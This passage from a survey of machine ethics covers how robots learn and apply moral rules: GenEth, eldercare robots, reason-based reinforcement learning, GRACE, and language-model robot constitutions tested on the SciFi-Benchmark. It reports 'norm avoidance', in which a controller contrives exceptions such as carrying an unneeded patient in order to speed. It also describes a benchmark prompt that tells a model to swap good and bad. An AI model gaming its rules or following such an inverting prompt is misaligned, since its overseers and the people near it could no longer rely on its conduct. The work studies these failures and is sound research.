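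Part of the problem is that the robot has to either bake or kill. If it could also do nothing, with a value of zero, doing nothing would dominate killing in M₁, and the Pareto figures would become 0.80 for baking and 0.20 for killing, the same as under the other two principles. A modeller who leaves out an obvious option can therefore make a robot much more tolerant of killing, however well it learns.

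The extension reduces the work of building models, but a person must still supply the causal links, the intentions and the list of candidate models. That list grows quickly with the number of consequences. Ten consequences that may each be good, bad or neutral give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 models. Lindner and colleagues planned to make the robot uncertain about causes and intentions too, and eventually to have it build its models from observation or conversation.

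### Approval and rightness

The probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 rest on the large assumption that people are four times as likely to praise something good as something that isn't. People also praise what benefits them, what they are used to and what they have misunderstood. A nurse who is pleased to see Mr. Smith exercising might praise the result without knowing that the robot lied to get it.

The update rule makes this worse, because one sanction exactly cancels one instance of praise. If an outcome gets n more praises than sanctions, the robot puts the odds that it is good at 4ⁿ to 1. When n is ten, the odds are over a million to one, even if all the praise came from one person or from people with the same prejudice.

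Lindner and colleagues have a partial answer. They separate what is good from what is right, and the robot learns only what is good. Its principles stay fixed, so under double effect no amount of praise for Mr. Smith's better health would permit the robot to use a bad means to achieve it. They also expect the evidence to conflict, and the probability of 0.2 allows for some misplaced praise. But this allowance works only if the errors are independent and fairly rare. If people regularly praised comforting falsehoods, the robot would learn to treat false beliefs as good, and double effect would no longer count them as a bad means.

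The robot also has to identify what the praise was for. In the example, the praise it observes is already labelled as praise for a cake. In a home, a smile might be a response to the exercise, the robot's politeness or something on television.

### Learning how duties rank from ethicists

Anderson and Anderson consult ethicists instead of counting approval. They build on W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, which are duties that hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. Defenders of the theory say it is often obvious which duty should take priority in a particular case, but they have not provided a general rule for deciding. GenEth tries to extract such a rule from such cases.

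Each action is a list of whole numbers, one for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. A case compares two actions, and consists of the preferred action's numbers minus the other's. The program learns a principle of the form

p(a₁, a₂) is true if Δd₁ ≥ v₁ and Δd₂ ≥ v₂ and … and Δdₘ ≥ vₘ

where Δd is the difference between the two actions on duty d, and v is a minimum that the program has to find. A principle can have several such clauses, and satisfying any one of them is enough. Unlike HERA's principles, which test whether one action is permissible, this kind of principle says which of two actions is preferable.

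The program finds the minimums by inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that derives logical rules from examples marked true or false. Anderson and Anderson illustrate it with a car that must decide whether to take control from its driver. The first two cases use three duties: preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy.

1. There is an object ahead, and the driver moves into a clear lane. The ethicist says to leave the driver in control. This scores (1, −1, 1) and taking over scores (1, −1, −1), so the difference is (0, 0, 2). The program also stores the reverse, (0, 0, −2), as an example of a wrong preference.
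2. The program starts with every minimum at −2, which accepts everything. It raises the minimums until the wrong example fails. One change is enough: Δautonomy ≥ −1.
3. In the next case, the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist says to take over, and the difference is (0, 2, −2). The current rule rejects this and accepts its reverse, so it has to change.
4. The program learns a rule with two clauses: either Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1, or Δlane ≥ 1. It accepts both correct preferences and rejects both wrong ones.

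The ethicist does not have to list the relevant duties in advance. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, GenEth flags the contradiction, and the ethicist must then name a feature that distinguishes them or use a wider scale. A later case, in which a driver brakes for a bale of hay with another car close behind, required a harm scale of −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1.

Six cases produced a principle with five clauses. One action is preferable to another if any of these holds:

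- It is better by at least 1 at staying in lane.
- It is better by at least 1 at preventing collisions.
- It is better by at least 1 at preventing imminent harm to people.
- It is better by at least 1 at keeping to the speed limit, and no more than 1 worse at preventing harm.
- It is no more than 1 worse on lane, autonomy, speed and harm.

This principle fits all six cases, including one in which the car should let a driver speed to hospital. But its first clause has no condition on harm. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a pedestrian. Taking over and steering back would score 2 points higher on staying in lane but 4 points lower on preventing harm. Taking over is preferable under the first clause, while leaving the driver alone is preferable under the third. When the principle holds in both directions, GenEth treats the two actions as equally good, so the car could do either.

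Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases can't cover everything and expect more cases to refine the principle. Adding the pedestrian case would indeed force the program to tighten the first clause. GenEth also suggests what kinds of case to add. But the program is designed to find the most general principle that fits its cases, so the principle is likely to miss whatever the cases leave out.

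They chose inductive logic programming partly because they had proved in earlier work that a fixed weight for each duty can't capture how duties interact. They also consider it better suited than statistical methods to small numbers of examples, which matters because clear cases in ethics are scarce. It also helps with explanation, because a robot can cite the clause that decided the matter and the cases behind that clause.

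### The Andersons' eldercare robot

In *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, Anderson and Anderson (2015) describe how a principle of this kind controlled a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot. They believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. Its task was to remind a patient to take medication. An overseer entered when the medication was due, how much harm missing it could cause, how much good taking it could do, and how many hours each would take. As time passed, the robot adjusted the scores of its actions, so the case for a reminder grew stronger as the harm came closer.

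A later version has more to choose from. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, give this example of its scores at one moment:

| Action | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
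| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Every action here scores 0 on the other three duties, which are to prevent harm, lack of interaction and prolonged immobility. The robot ranks the actions by its principle and carries out the top one, in this case reminding the patient. Reminding scores 2 higher than charging on honouring commitments and 2 lower on staying ready. The two actions would tie if these duties had equal weight, so the principle gives priority to the commitment. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) reports implementing the approach both in simulation and on a physical robot.

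In this design, the robot chooses all its actions on ethical grounds, including when to charge its battery. Anderson and Anderson regard this as an advantage over systems that only rule out actions, because behaving well also means helping people. They imagine a care home resident who puts off taking his medication. The robot accepts this at first, because his autonomy outweighs a small benefit. When he ignores a second reminder and will soon be in pain, the robot explains the problem to him and then fetches a nurse.

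### Testing the principles against ethicists

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth with what they called an "Ethical Turing Test", in which they gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions and compared their answers with the program's. The questions covered four areas: medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or about 88%. All five ethicists matched it on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

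The 88% agreement is a good result, but weaker than it seems. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned from, so it was bound to give the answers it had been taught. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%. The test also does not show how the program would handle cases chosen to find gaps in its principles.

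The answers also bear on whether ethicists agree only about easy cases. The method depends on consensus, yet at least one of five ethicists dissented on 11 of the 28 questions. They disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment. This is very close to Mr. Smith's situation, in which a robot has to decide how hard to press someone who doesn't want to exercise.

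Anderson and Anderson reply that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. They also think autonomous systems are less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. GenEth can at least show whether people disagree about which features matter, to what degree they are present, or how much weight they should have.

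A care robot can't always avoid contested cases, though. If a patient refuses medication, the robot must either accept the refusal or do something about it. Even handing the decision to a human isn't neutral. In the table above, notifying the overseer has the worst score for respecting the patient's autonomy, and whoever set that score had already taken a position on part of the dispute.

### Learning from the person in care

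Misselhorn considers the Andersons' work the most detailed and promising attempt to give a care system moral capacities, but she objects to its reliance on ethicists. It is unclear what makes someone an expert in ethics, and in her view moral decisions have to be justified to the people they affect. She also finds the three duties in their early care system (autonomy, doing good and avoiding harm) too coarse, because they do not distinguish physical health from mental well-being and leave out dignity and privacy. This objection is weaker now that GenEth can add duties as cases require them, although none of the seven in the later robot concerns privacy or dignity. Finally, their system learns rules from cases but applies the same rules to everyone. She classes the system as top-down because it starts from general moral principles, and she attributes its faults to this.

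Her own proposal, a hybrid of fixed values and learning, draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach, which lists what people need for well-being and are morally entitled to, such as life, bodily health and the chance to form their own idea of a good life. Misselhorn describes four steps:

1. Researchers interview older people about which values matter to them in care, and use the capabilities approach to sort the answers.
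2. They write scenarios in which these values conflict. For example, should the system constantly monitor someone's medical condition and report it to a hospital? That may be good for health but bad for privacy.
3. Programmers turn the scenarios and values into algorithms.
4. Each user chooses between options in the scenarios, and the system builds a profile of how that person ranks the values. It keeps adjusting the profile as the user comments on its decisions.

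A user who worries more about health than privacy would get the monitoring, and someone with the opposite priorities would not. This goes further than HERA's extension, in which the robot learns one set of values for everyone.

Some researchers still consult experts rather than users. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed the literature to compile a list of values for robots in healthcare, education and private homes, then had two focus groups of technology ethicists validate it. The list is for designers, who could still ask users how to rank the values.

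A user's profile may conflict with the user's own interests. Misselhorn discusses one form of this conflict, adaptive preferences (preferences distorted by hardship or oppression). For example, some old people feel useless and believe they don't deserve treatment. If such a person ranks health low, the robot will do less to protect it.

She rejects the idea that experts should therefore decide, because people in a liberal democracy have the right to choose their own conception of the good. She thinks it is better to discuss the problem with them in interviews or focus groups. She also argues that starting from a list of capabilities helps, because the list does not depend on what any one person has come to expect.

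This reply is convincing for the first step, where researchers are present and can ask why someone wants so little, but less so for the fourth, where the user is alone with the robot. The list ensures that health is among the values, but the proposal sets no minimum weight for it. Two men could both rank health low, one because he prizes his independence and the other because he thinks he is a burden. If they made the same choices in every scenario, the robot would treat them alike. That would be respectful to the first man, but the second needs someone to talk to him.

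Misselhorn restricts the system to people who live at home, are physically frail and can still make fundamental decisions about their lives. She would not use it in care homes, or let the owner of a self-driving car set its values in this way, because a car affects many people besides its owner. She gives relatives and carers no say over the user's profile. The restriction to people who can decide for themselves is hard to maintain over years of care, since a user may develop dementia after the robot arrives. Her system would monitor itself and switch off after a serious fault, but it has no comparable check on whether the user can still make fundamental decisions.

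## Moral rules that constrain a learned controller

The robots described so far choose from a short list of actions that someone has written down. A robot that moves among people needs many small movements, and engineers often use reinforcement learning to train the part that chooses them, the learned controller. Each action earns a numerical reward, and over many attempts the controller learns a policy, a way of choosing an action in every situation, that earns as much reward as possible in the long run. The obvious way to make such a robot behave ethically is to reduce its reward whenever it does wrong.

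*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) compares this method with an alternative in a small simulated world where a robot has to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People also use the bridge, and the robot may knock them into the river if it bumps into them. Other people fall in from the shore. Nobody can climb out alone, so anyone in the water eventually drowns unless the robot pulls them out.

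### Why a penalty is not enough

Suppose the designer subtracts 1 from the robot's reward for each person it pushes into the water and adds some amount R for each rescue. Someone is drowning on the far side of the bridge, and someone else is in the way. If the robot hurries, it will certainly reach the drowning person, but it has a 0.5 chance of pushing the other one in. If it waits one step, the way will be clear, but the drowning person has a 0.1 chance of going under first. Hurrying lowers the expected reward by 0.5 and waiting lowers it by 0.1 × R, so the robot hurries only if R is greater than 5.

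With R = 4.8, the robot waits. If the chance of drowning rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the expected loss from waiting becomes 0.11 × 4.8 = 0.528, and the robot hurries. Dargasz uses the same change in probability as an example of a difference that probably doesn't matter morally but could still reverse what a reward-trained robot does. This tipping point follows from the reward values and how this particular world works, and the designer never chose it.

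Such a robot can't give a proper reason either. Its network estimates the total future reward of each action, so it could report that hurrying scored higher than waiting. But the score combines the package, the rescue and the push into one number, and contains no fact that anyone could dispute. Alcaraz (2026) adds in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* that designers who use penalties can't be sure what the controller has learned. It may favour some norms (rules about what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted) over others, or break one deliberately.

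A penalty does come with a guarantee under special conditions. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues devised a way to compute how much weight moral reward needs, and Dargasz used it to train a rival to her own robot. It replaces the reward with

R₀ + w(R_N + R_E)

where R₀ is the reward for the task, R_N contains the penalties for violations and R_E the rewards for praiseworthy acts. The method finds the smallest w for which every optimal policy also earns the most moral reward possible. In the bridge world, 0.53 was enough if the robot always started from the same place. If it could start anywhere, w had to be 3.56, because the robot might be about to deliver its package when it had to turn back for a rescue.

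The guarantee covers optimal policies, so it applies to a real controller only if training produces a policy close enough to optimal. The method also needs a complete list of possible situations and a world in which nothing happens by chance, and a private home meets neither condition. Even in simulation, the calculation exceeded Dargasz's two-hour limit on a 9-by-9 grid.

### Default rules and priorities

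Dargasz's alternative keeps the learned controller but adds a moral module that reasons with explicit rules, following an earlier proposal by Baum and colleagues. She argues that a reward function scores actions only by their outcomes and so commits the designer to consequentialism, while a fixed list of rules commits the designer to deontology. Dennis noted that people manage without either theory. Dargasz argues that they do so by responding to reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action.

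The module represents reasons as default rules, using a logic that the philosopher John Horty developed. A default rule X → Y means that the fact X is a reason for doing Y, though a stronger reason may override it. The bridge robot needs two:

- δ₁: someone is on the bridge → do not push them off
- δ₂: someone is in the water → rescue them.

A reason theory is a set of such rules, D, with an order of priority among them, <, where δ₁ < δ₂ means that δ₂ has priority over δ₁. Adding the facts of the current situation, W, gives what Horty calls a default theory, ⟨W, D, <⟩.

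The module then has to work out which rules to accept. For any candidate set S of accepted rules, a rule is:

- *triggered* if its condition follows from W and the conclusions of the rules in S
- *conflicted* if W and those conclusions imply the opposite of its own conclusion
- *defeated* if a triggered rule with higher priority has a conclusion that, together with W, implies the opposite of its own
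- *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

A set of rules S is a "proper scenario" if it contains exactly the rules that are binding given S. The robot's obligations are the conclusions of the rules in a proper scenario.

Suppose the robot is about to step onto the bridge, with one person directly in front of it and another in the water. It first checks whether it can fulfil both duties. The duty not to push rules out one of its six possible actions, stepping forward. The duty to rescue allows only the action that the robot's rescue network would choose, which here is also stepping forward. No action satisfies both duties, so the module adds "not both" to W and tests each candidate set:

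| Accepted rules | Without a ranking | With δ₁ < δ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| none | not proper, since both rules are binding | not proper, since δ₂ is binding |
| δ₁ only | proper | not proper, since δ₂ defeats δ₁ |
| δ₂ only | proper | proper |
| both | not proper, since the rules conflict | not proper, since the rules conflict |

The ranking leaves the rescue as the only proper scenario. Without it, there are two, and the robot picks one at random so that it doesn't get stuck.

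The robot's response depends on the kind of obligation. A rescue is a moral goal, so the rescue network takes over from the delivery network. Not pushing people is a constraint, so the robot continues its delivery while a filter rejects any move that would push someone.

### How a correction changes the rules

The robot starts with no rules at all, and an adviser (Dargasz's "moral judge") corrects it case by case. Suppose the robot has learned both rules but no ranking, picks δ₁ at random and moves on towards its delivery point. The adviser responds with a pair: the obligation that the robot should have met (rescue) and the fact that made it an obligation (someone is in the water). The robot then:

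1. adds the rule "someone is in the water → rescue them", if it doesn't have it yet
2. ranks that rule above every rule it had just acted on
3. fills in any rankings that follow from the new one.

In this case the rule already exists, so the only change is that δ₂ now has priority over δ₁. One correction is enough because the adviser names the reason, whereas GenEth, the Andersons' program, has to search for a principle that fits its cases. The robot can also later explain that it stepped forward because someone was in the water, and that this reason has priority over the one against pushing.

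The ranking is the same in every context. Horty also describes a version in which reasons can change the order, but Dargasz uses the simpler one. Her published algorithm only adds rankings, so an inconsistent adviser could create a loop. If the adviser put rescue first in one case and not pushing first in another, each rule would rank above the other. In a conflict, each would then defeat the other, the empty set would become a proper scenario, and the robot would be free to ignore both people. Other ways of ranking norms might avoid this, but a designer who keeps this one should at least make the robot check for loops.

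### Results in the bridge world

Dargasz tested the robot on a 7-by-7 grid. The adviser was a program with fixed rules that gave priority to rescue, and the simulator supplied the morally relevant facts as correct labels. The table compares the robot with the reward-trained rival over 1,000 episodes per test. It lists rescues next to the number of episodes in which somebody was in the water.

| Test | Reason-based robot | Reward-trained robot |
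|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested in the same world | 1,000 deliveries, 631 rescues (631), 44 pushes | 1,000 deliveries, 874 rescues (874), no pushes |
| Place where people fall in moved after training | 1,000 deliveries, 99 rescues (396), no pushes | 1,000 deliveries, 61 rescues (791), 7 pushes |
| Larger world, with three bridges and four people | 1,000 deliveries, 568 rescues (577), 40 pushes | not trained, since computing the weight took too long |

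In the first test, the reason-based robot found a conflict between its duties in 44 episodes and pushed someone 44 times, as its adviser had taught it to do. The reward-trained robot rescued everybody without pushing anyone. It had learned that there was enough time to wait one step for the bridge to clear. It had also learned where people fell in, so it went to wait there.

Dargasz considers this overfitting, meaning the controller had learned the quirks of one small world. Her adviser was not supposed to know how long people could stay afloat, and without that knowledge it is reasonable to hurry. The second test partly supports her, because the rival did very badly once people fell in somewhere else. But the reason-based robot also did badly, because its rescue network kept heading for the old place. It was easier to fix, since retraining that one network was enough, whereas the rival needed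 a new weight and had to learn everything again.

Overfitting only partly explains the 44 pushes. The duty to rescue allows only the one action that the rescue network prefers, so waiting even one step counts as a breach. The robot therefore found a conflict in situations where it could have met both duties. If someone asked why it had pushed a person in, it would answer that its duties conflicted, which would accurately describe its reasoning but not the situation.

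Dargasz also put the robot directly into this conflict 1,000 times in a world with chance events. A collision pushed the person in with probability 0.5, and someone in the water drowned with probability 0.1 at each step. The robot pushed people in 456 times and completed 761 rescues. When she raised the chance of drowning to 0.3, it pushed people in 450 times and completed only 413 rescues. The ranking does not depend on probabilities. Dargasz acknowledges that critics could call this fanatical, as they do strict deontology, and she suggests that later versions should be able to treat expected outcomes as reasons.

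Another of her experiments compared adding moral rules to a finished controller with training under those rules from the start. In a world with two bridges, one person stood permanently on the left one. One robot learned its delivery route without the filter, and the shortest route led over the left bridge. With the filter then switched on, it kept trying to step onto that bridge and made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes. A robot trained with the filter on from the start used the other bridge and made all 1,000 deliveries without pushing anyone.

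### GRACE

GRACE extends this architecture from the bridge robot to AI agents of almost any design, and Dargasz is one of its developers. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* specifies what each part takes in and gives out:

| Part | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Moral module | observations, and corrections from the adviser | the permitted types of action, with an optional justification |
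| Decision module | observations, and the permitted types of action | one specific action, the most useful for its task within those limits |
| Moral adviser | the situation and the action taken | nothing if the action was acceptable; otherwise the action, the type of action expected instead, and the reason |

The moral module reasons only about types of action, such as "protect this information", and not about specific actions, such as dialling a particular number, because people have reasons to respect privacy but not to press certain keys. A guard then checks that the specific action belongs to a permitted type. The adviser can be a user, a committee of experts or a set of principles that came out of public debate.

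The worked example is a hypothetical therapy assistant based on a language model, though the developers stress that they don't recommend rushing AI into therapy. The assistant starts with two rules, to protect sensitive data and to follow the patient's explicit wishes, and the second has priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. Their location is sensitive data, so only the first rule applies. The assistant can't alert anyone without revealing the location, so it does nothing. The adviser objects that it should have reported the danger because harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds this as a third rule and ranks it above the rule about data.

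In a second version, the patient also asks the assistant not to intervene. The rule about wishes then also applies, and nobody has ranked it against the rule about harm. The moral module therefore permits the assistant either to report the danger or not to intervene, and the decision module chooses between them.

The justification consists of the rules, the relevant observations and the inferences from them. The same steps produced the list of permitted actions, so the explanation of why an action was permitted is faithful by construction. The justification doesn't cover the final choice among those actions. In the second version, the assistant could explain why it was allowed to call for help and why it was allowed not to, but an ordinary learned system would make the choice. GRACE's developers see this freedom as an advantage, because a neural network can estimate how great the danger really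 is. A person who wanted to know why nobody came would still not learn the reason from the moral module. The adviser could rank the two rules in a further correction, but would have to notice the gap first, perhaps only after someone had come to harm.

GRACE is still a concept with no measured results, though two proof-of-concept programs exist, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. The developers plan to measure how much the moral module slows an agent down or reduces its performance, how reliably the agent keeps to its norms, and how well the system works with human advisers. They also plan to study the quality of its justifications. They could also test whether an already trained agent can still do its task once GRACE is added. GRACE is supposed to contain an agent without modifying its core, but in the bridge experiments, the robot whose filter was added only after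 training could no longer deliver anything.

### Norms in training, and a governor for robot arms

Alcaraz builds the norms into the training. In this pipeline, called π-NoCCHIO, advisers represent people with different interests in the robot's behaviour, and a component called the judge uses their arguments to determine which norms apply. One argument can make a norm irrelevant in a given context, and another can reinstate it. For example, a medical emergency on board might suspend a taxi's norm against speeding, and children beside the road might restore it. The robot can cite these arguments, much as it can cite Horty's rules. Writing out every exception by hand would take a long time, so Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts them from data.

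A controller that seeks reward may learn to bring about an exception to a norm instead of obeying the norm, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. For example, the taxi might pick up a patient it had no need to carry so that it may speed. Every step would be permissible, and the robot could give a correct reason for each. Alcaraz considers this a concern for other systems of this kind too, and proposes ways to reduce it.

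Alcaraz tested the pipeline in several versions of Taxi, a toy driving simulation, and tracked the reward and the number of violations during training. Alcaraz leaves formal guarantees to future work. For now, the pipeline can explain which norms apply, but whether the robot obeys them depends on how well it has learned.

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, take a much simpler approach. Their governor for robot arms reads a written description of a task and decides whether the arm may carry it out. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on a public dataset of actions that people had labelled as morally acceptable or unacceptable. The model outputs a probability for each of these two classes, and the governor combines them into a risk score:

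R = 0.6 × p_unsafe + 0.2 × (1 − max(p)) + 0.2 × Var(p)

The first term reflects how likely the task is to be unsafe, the second how uncertain the model is, and the third how far apart the two probabilities are. The arm performs the task if R is below a threshold and otherwise moves to a safe position.

Because there are only two classes, p_unsafe determines all three terms of the formula, and R always rises when p_unsafe rises. A threshold for R therefore gives exactly the same decisions as some threshold for p_unsafe alone, although the formula seems to let uncertainty stop a task that looks safe on balance. The third term also adds to the risk score even when the model is certain that a task is safe.

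On the fifth of the dataset held out for testing, the model classified 2,039 of 2,782 descriptions correctly, or 73%. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable actions, about a third, and raised false alarms for 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones, about 22%. A conservative safety filter should raise too many alarms rather than too few, so these results don't fit Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut's description of the governor as one. The model also overfitted badly, as its error measure fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training data but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on new data.

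They then applied the governor to simulated descriptions of tasks for a robot arm, without using a physical arm, and report that tasks with a risk of physical harm consistently received high scores. They call the design neuro-symbolic, but the threshold is the only explicit rule in the algorithm. If the arm refused a task, it could report a high score but not the reason for it, which is the same weakness as a reward function.

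### When the rule is right but the label is wrong

A moral module can only reason about the facts it receives. If a robot's camera misses a person in the water, even a good rescue rule will not trigger. Similarly, a rule might tell the robot in Mr. Smith's home to stop pressing him once he had refused, but it would not trigger if the speech recognition misclassified his refusal as a joke.

None of these projects has tested this problem on a physical robot. The bridge robot received its facts from the simulator, so its results describe a robot that knows exactly where everyone is. One of Dargasz's experiments still shows what the problem can look like, because the filter depended on a network that had learned which moves would push someone in. She trained the robot with a person always on the left bridge, then moved that person to the right one. The module still had the correct label and rule.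 But the network had been trained without anyone on the right bridge and classified it as safe, and the robot pushed people in 438 times in 1,000 episodes. The reward-trained robot did so only 195 times after the same change, although it also failed to make more than half of its deliveries.

Retraining that network stopped the pushing, but the robot delivered only 586 of 1,000 packages because its delivery network still favored the right bridge. A second round of retraining restored all 1,000 deliveries. Dargasz recommends replacing her prototype filter with established methods from safe reinforcement learning and training on more varied worlds. These changes would help the robot handle a person who has moved, but would not enable it to detect that its labels were wrong.

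In GRACE, the guard's check may be only probabilistic, and the decision module may consider how confident it is that an action is of a permitted type. This helps when the system detects its own uncertainty. GRACE relies on the adviser to correct other mistakes. After a correction, the moral module determines whether its list of permitted actions was wrong or the decision module departed from the list.

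This diagnosis does not account for mistakes in perception. Suppose the bridge robot has both rules but no ranking between them, fails to see a person in the water, and waits because someone is on the bridge. The adviser replies that it should have attempted a rescue because someone was in the water. The robot already has that rule and failed only to see the person, but the update still ranks the rule above the one against pushing. As a result, the robot may later push someone into the water. To prevent this, the robot would have to check, before changing any rule, whether it had recognised the fact that the adviser cites.

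Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut deliberately rely on the arm's ordinary safety controls to handle hazards in the room. Their governor would give "hand over the knife" the same score whether or not a child was reaching for the blade. They plan to add cameras, sensors that detect how close people are, and physiological signals. These would give the governor the information it lacks, but interpreting them would require a trained model, which could mislabel a scene too. Language models, which some designers now use to describe a scene to the rest of the system, could make the same mistake.

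Separate labels at least make such mistakes easier to find. Dargasz's robot displays which facts it has labeled true or false and which obligations follow. If someone is struggling in the river and the display marks "person in the water" as false, a bystander can see which label to correct.

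## Language models that apply written principles

Even a robot with perfect moral rules has to find out what is happening around it. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (Briggs, 2012) illustrates this with a deliberately trivial example. A robot in a room with several towers of soda cans has one rule, that it is wrong to knock down a tower that does not belong to its operator. The red tower belongs to someone who is away. The robot refuses an order to knock it down. But when the operator steers the robot in front of the red tower and tells it to go straight, it drives into the cans, because nobody told it that going straight would knock them over. A programmer could add this information, but would then also have to cover cases where the red tower is hidden behind another tower or a neighbouring tower topples onto it.

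The operator can also lie. If the robot believes everything it hears, it will accept a false claim that its sensor is faulty and the red tower is green. If it trusts its sensors more than its operator, it will still accept a false claim that the owner has given the tower away. Briggs imagines a robot that stops believing the operator after the first forbidden order. The operator can't fool this robot, but it is useless to an operator who forgot which tower was which. He suggests the robot should find out whether the operator knows the rule, realises what the command will do, and wants it done anyway.

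The rule is correct in all of these cases, but the robot fails because of the facts it works with. HERA also depends on a person to write its model. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* describes a similar limit in psychology, where symbolic models of moral judgment are easy to interpret but need a formal description of each problem and cannot process ordinary language.

Language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, have learned much of the common sense that Briggs's programmer would have had to write by hand, such as what happens to a tower of cans when something drives into it. Vision-language models have learned it too, and they also accept images, so they can describe a scene in words. Neither kind of model is obviously better at dealing with an operator who lies.

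### Where the rules are kept

A designer can put moral rules in the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. Robotics researchers call such a list of rules a constitution. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a language model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of principles, so that developers need fewer human ratings. Because this method applies the rules during training, the finished model does not need them in its prompt. A third option is a separate logic program that computes the verdict from facts supplied by a language model.

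How a robot is given its principles affects what people can check. A family can read and change a constitution in the prompt, but nothing forces the model to follow it. Rules used in training are always present in some form, but nobody can read them by inspecting the finished model. A logic program applies its rules exactly as written, but only to the facts that the language model passes to it.

*Are You the A-hole?* applies the third arrangement to cases from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model turns written explanations of people's judgments into logical statements with weights, and a solver looks for the verdict most consistent with them. The solver's verdicts differed from the popular ones 62% of the time.

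### Generating a robot constitution

Semantic safety concerns harms that depend on what objects are and what people are doing, such as handing over a knife while a child is reaching for the blade. It differs from collision avoidance, which engineers have long programmed into robots. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes deriving semantic safety rules from data instead of writing abstract laws like Asimov's. A model examines undesirable situations, writes rules to counter them and condenses the rules into a constitution. An automatic process then amends the rules, usually making them more general. The paper also introduces ASIMOV, a semantic safety test based mostly on hospital injury reports and images from real robots.

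Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, applied a similar method to 824 works of science fiction and popular science. The language model does nearly all the work:

1. It lists the moments in each work when a robot or AI made a decision. It relies on what it remembers from training and does not read the works again.
2. For each moment, it describes the situation and the action taken, and invents better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions with 53,384 possible answers.
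3. It writes rules that would prevent the bad actions and allow the good ones, more than 13,000 in all.
4. It assembles a constitution by considering random rules one at a time. It rejects a rule that has ethical problems, and when two rules overlap it keeps the more important one. For a constitution of 128 rules, it accepted about 6% of the candidates.
5. It amends each rule by listing possible ethical problems with it and rewriting it, up to ten times.

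The amendments are needed because science fiction is full of conflict. The model used Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* to derive a rule against starting violence towards humans "unless in immediate self-defense". A robot could use that exception to justify hurting someone, and the fifth amendment removed it by forbidding self-defence that puts any human at risk.

The same model proposes, criticises and approves the rules, so a problem it does not recognise will remain after every round. Sermanet and colleagues say that committees and experts must review a constitution before anyone uses it in a real robot.

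### Scores on the SciFi-Benchmark

To test the constitutions, three people labelled 264 answers to 51 of the questions, taken from six works including *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. The main results cover the 189 answers on which all three agreed. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model since replaced by newer ones, judged the same answers. It had to decide whether each answer violated the constitution in its prompt or, if the prompt contained no constitution, whether the answer was desirable. In a second test, the prompt also told the model to swap its understanding of good and bad.

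| Constitution | Rules | Agreement with people | Agreement with good and bad swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 79.4% | 23.3% |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 1 | 91.0% | 44.4% |
| Four random science-fiction rules | 4 | 90.5% | 43.9% |
| Asimov's three laws | 3 | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended once | 3 | 95.8% | 45.0% |
| Science-fiction rules, merged and amended ten times | 128 | 91.5% | 92.3% |

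Sermanet and colleagues summarise this as an improvement from 79.4% to 95.8% in normal use and from 23.3% to 92.3% under attack. No single constitution achieved both of the higher scores. Asimov's laws scored 95.8% in normal use after one amendment, but that amendment lowered their score under attack from 70.9% to 45.0%.

The improvement in normal use may also have little to do with the content of the rules. Telling the model to do what is best for humanity adds almost no information, yet it raised agreement to 91.0%. Adding a constitution also changed the question from whether an answer is desirable to whether it breaks a given rule, which is usually easier to judge. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that this put the model without a constitution at a disadvantage. The differences between constitutions are also small. The best constitution scored 181 out of 189, and Asimov's original laws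 scored 172. With 182 constitutions tested on the same answers, some would do well by luck.

Sermanet and colleagues suggest that specific rules hold up under attack by the swapped prompt because the model can apply them without any notion of good and bad. For example, a robot can tell whether it has left a fenced area even if it has been told that evil is good. The drawback is that specific rules make a constitution long. The one that did best under attack has 309,457 characters, about as many as a novel, so few people would read it, and including it in every prompt would slow the robot down.

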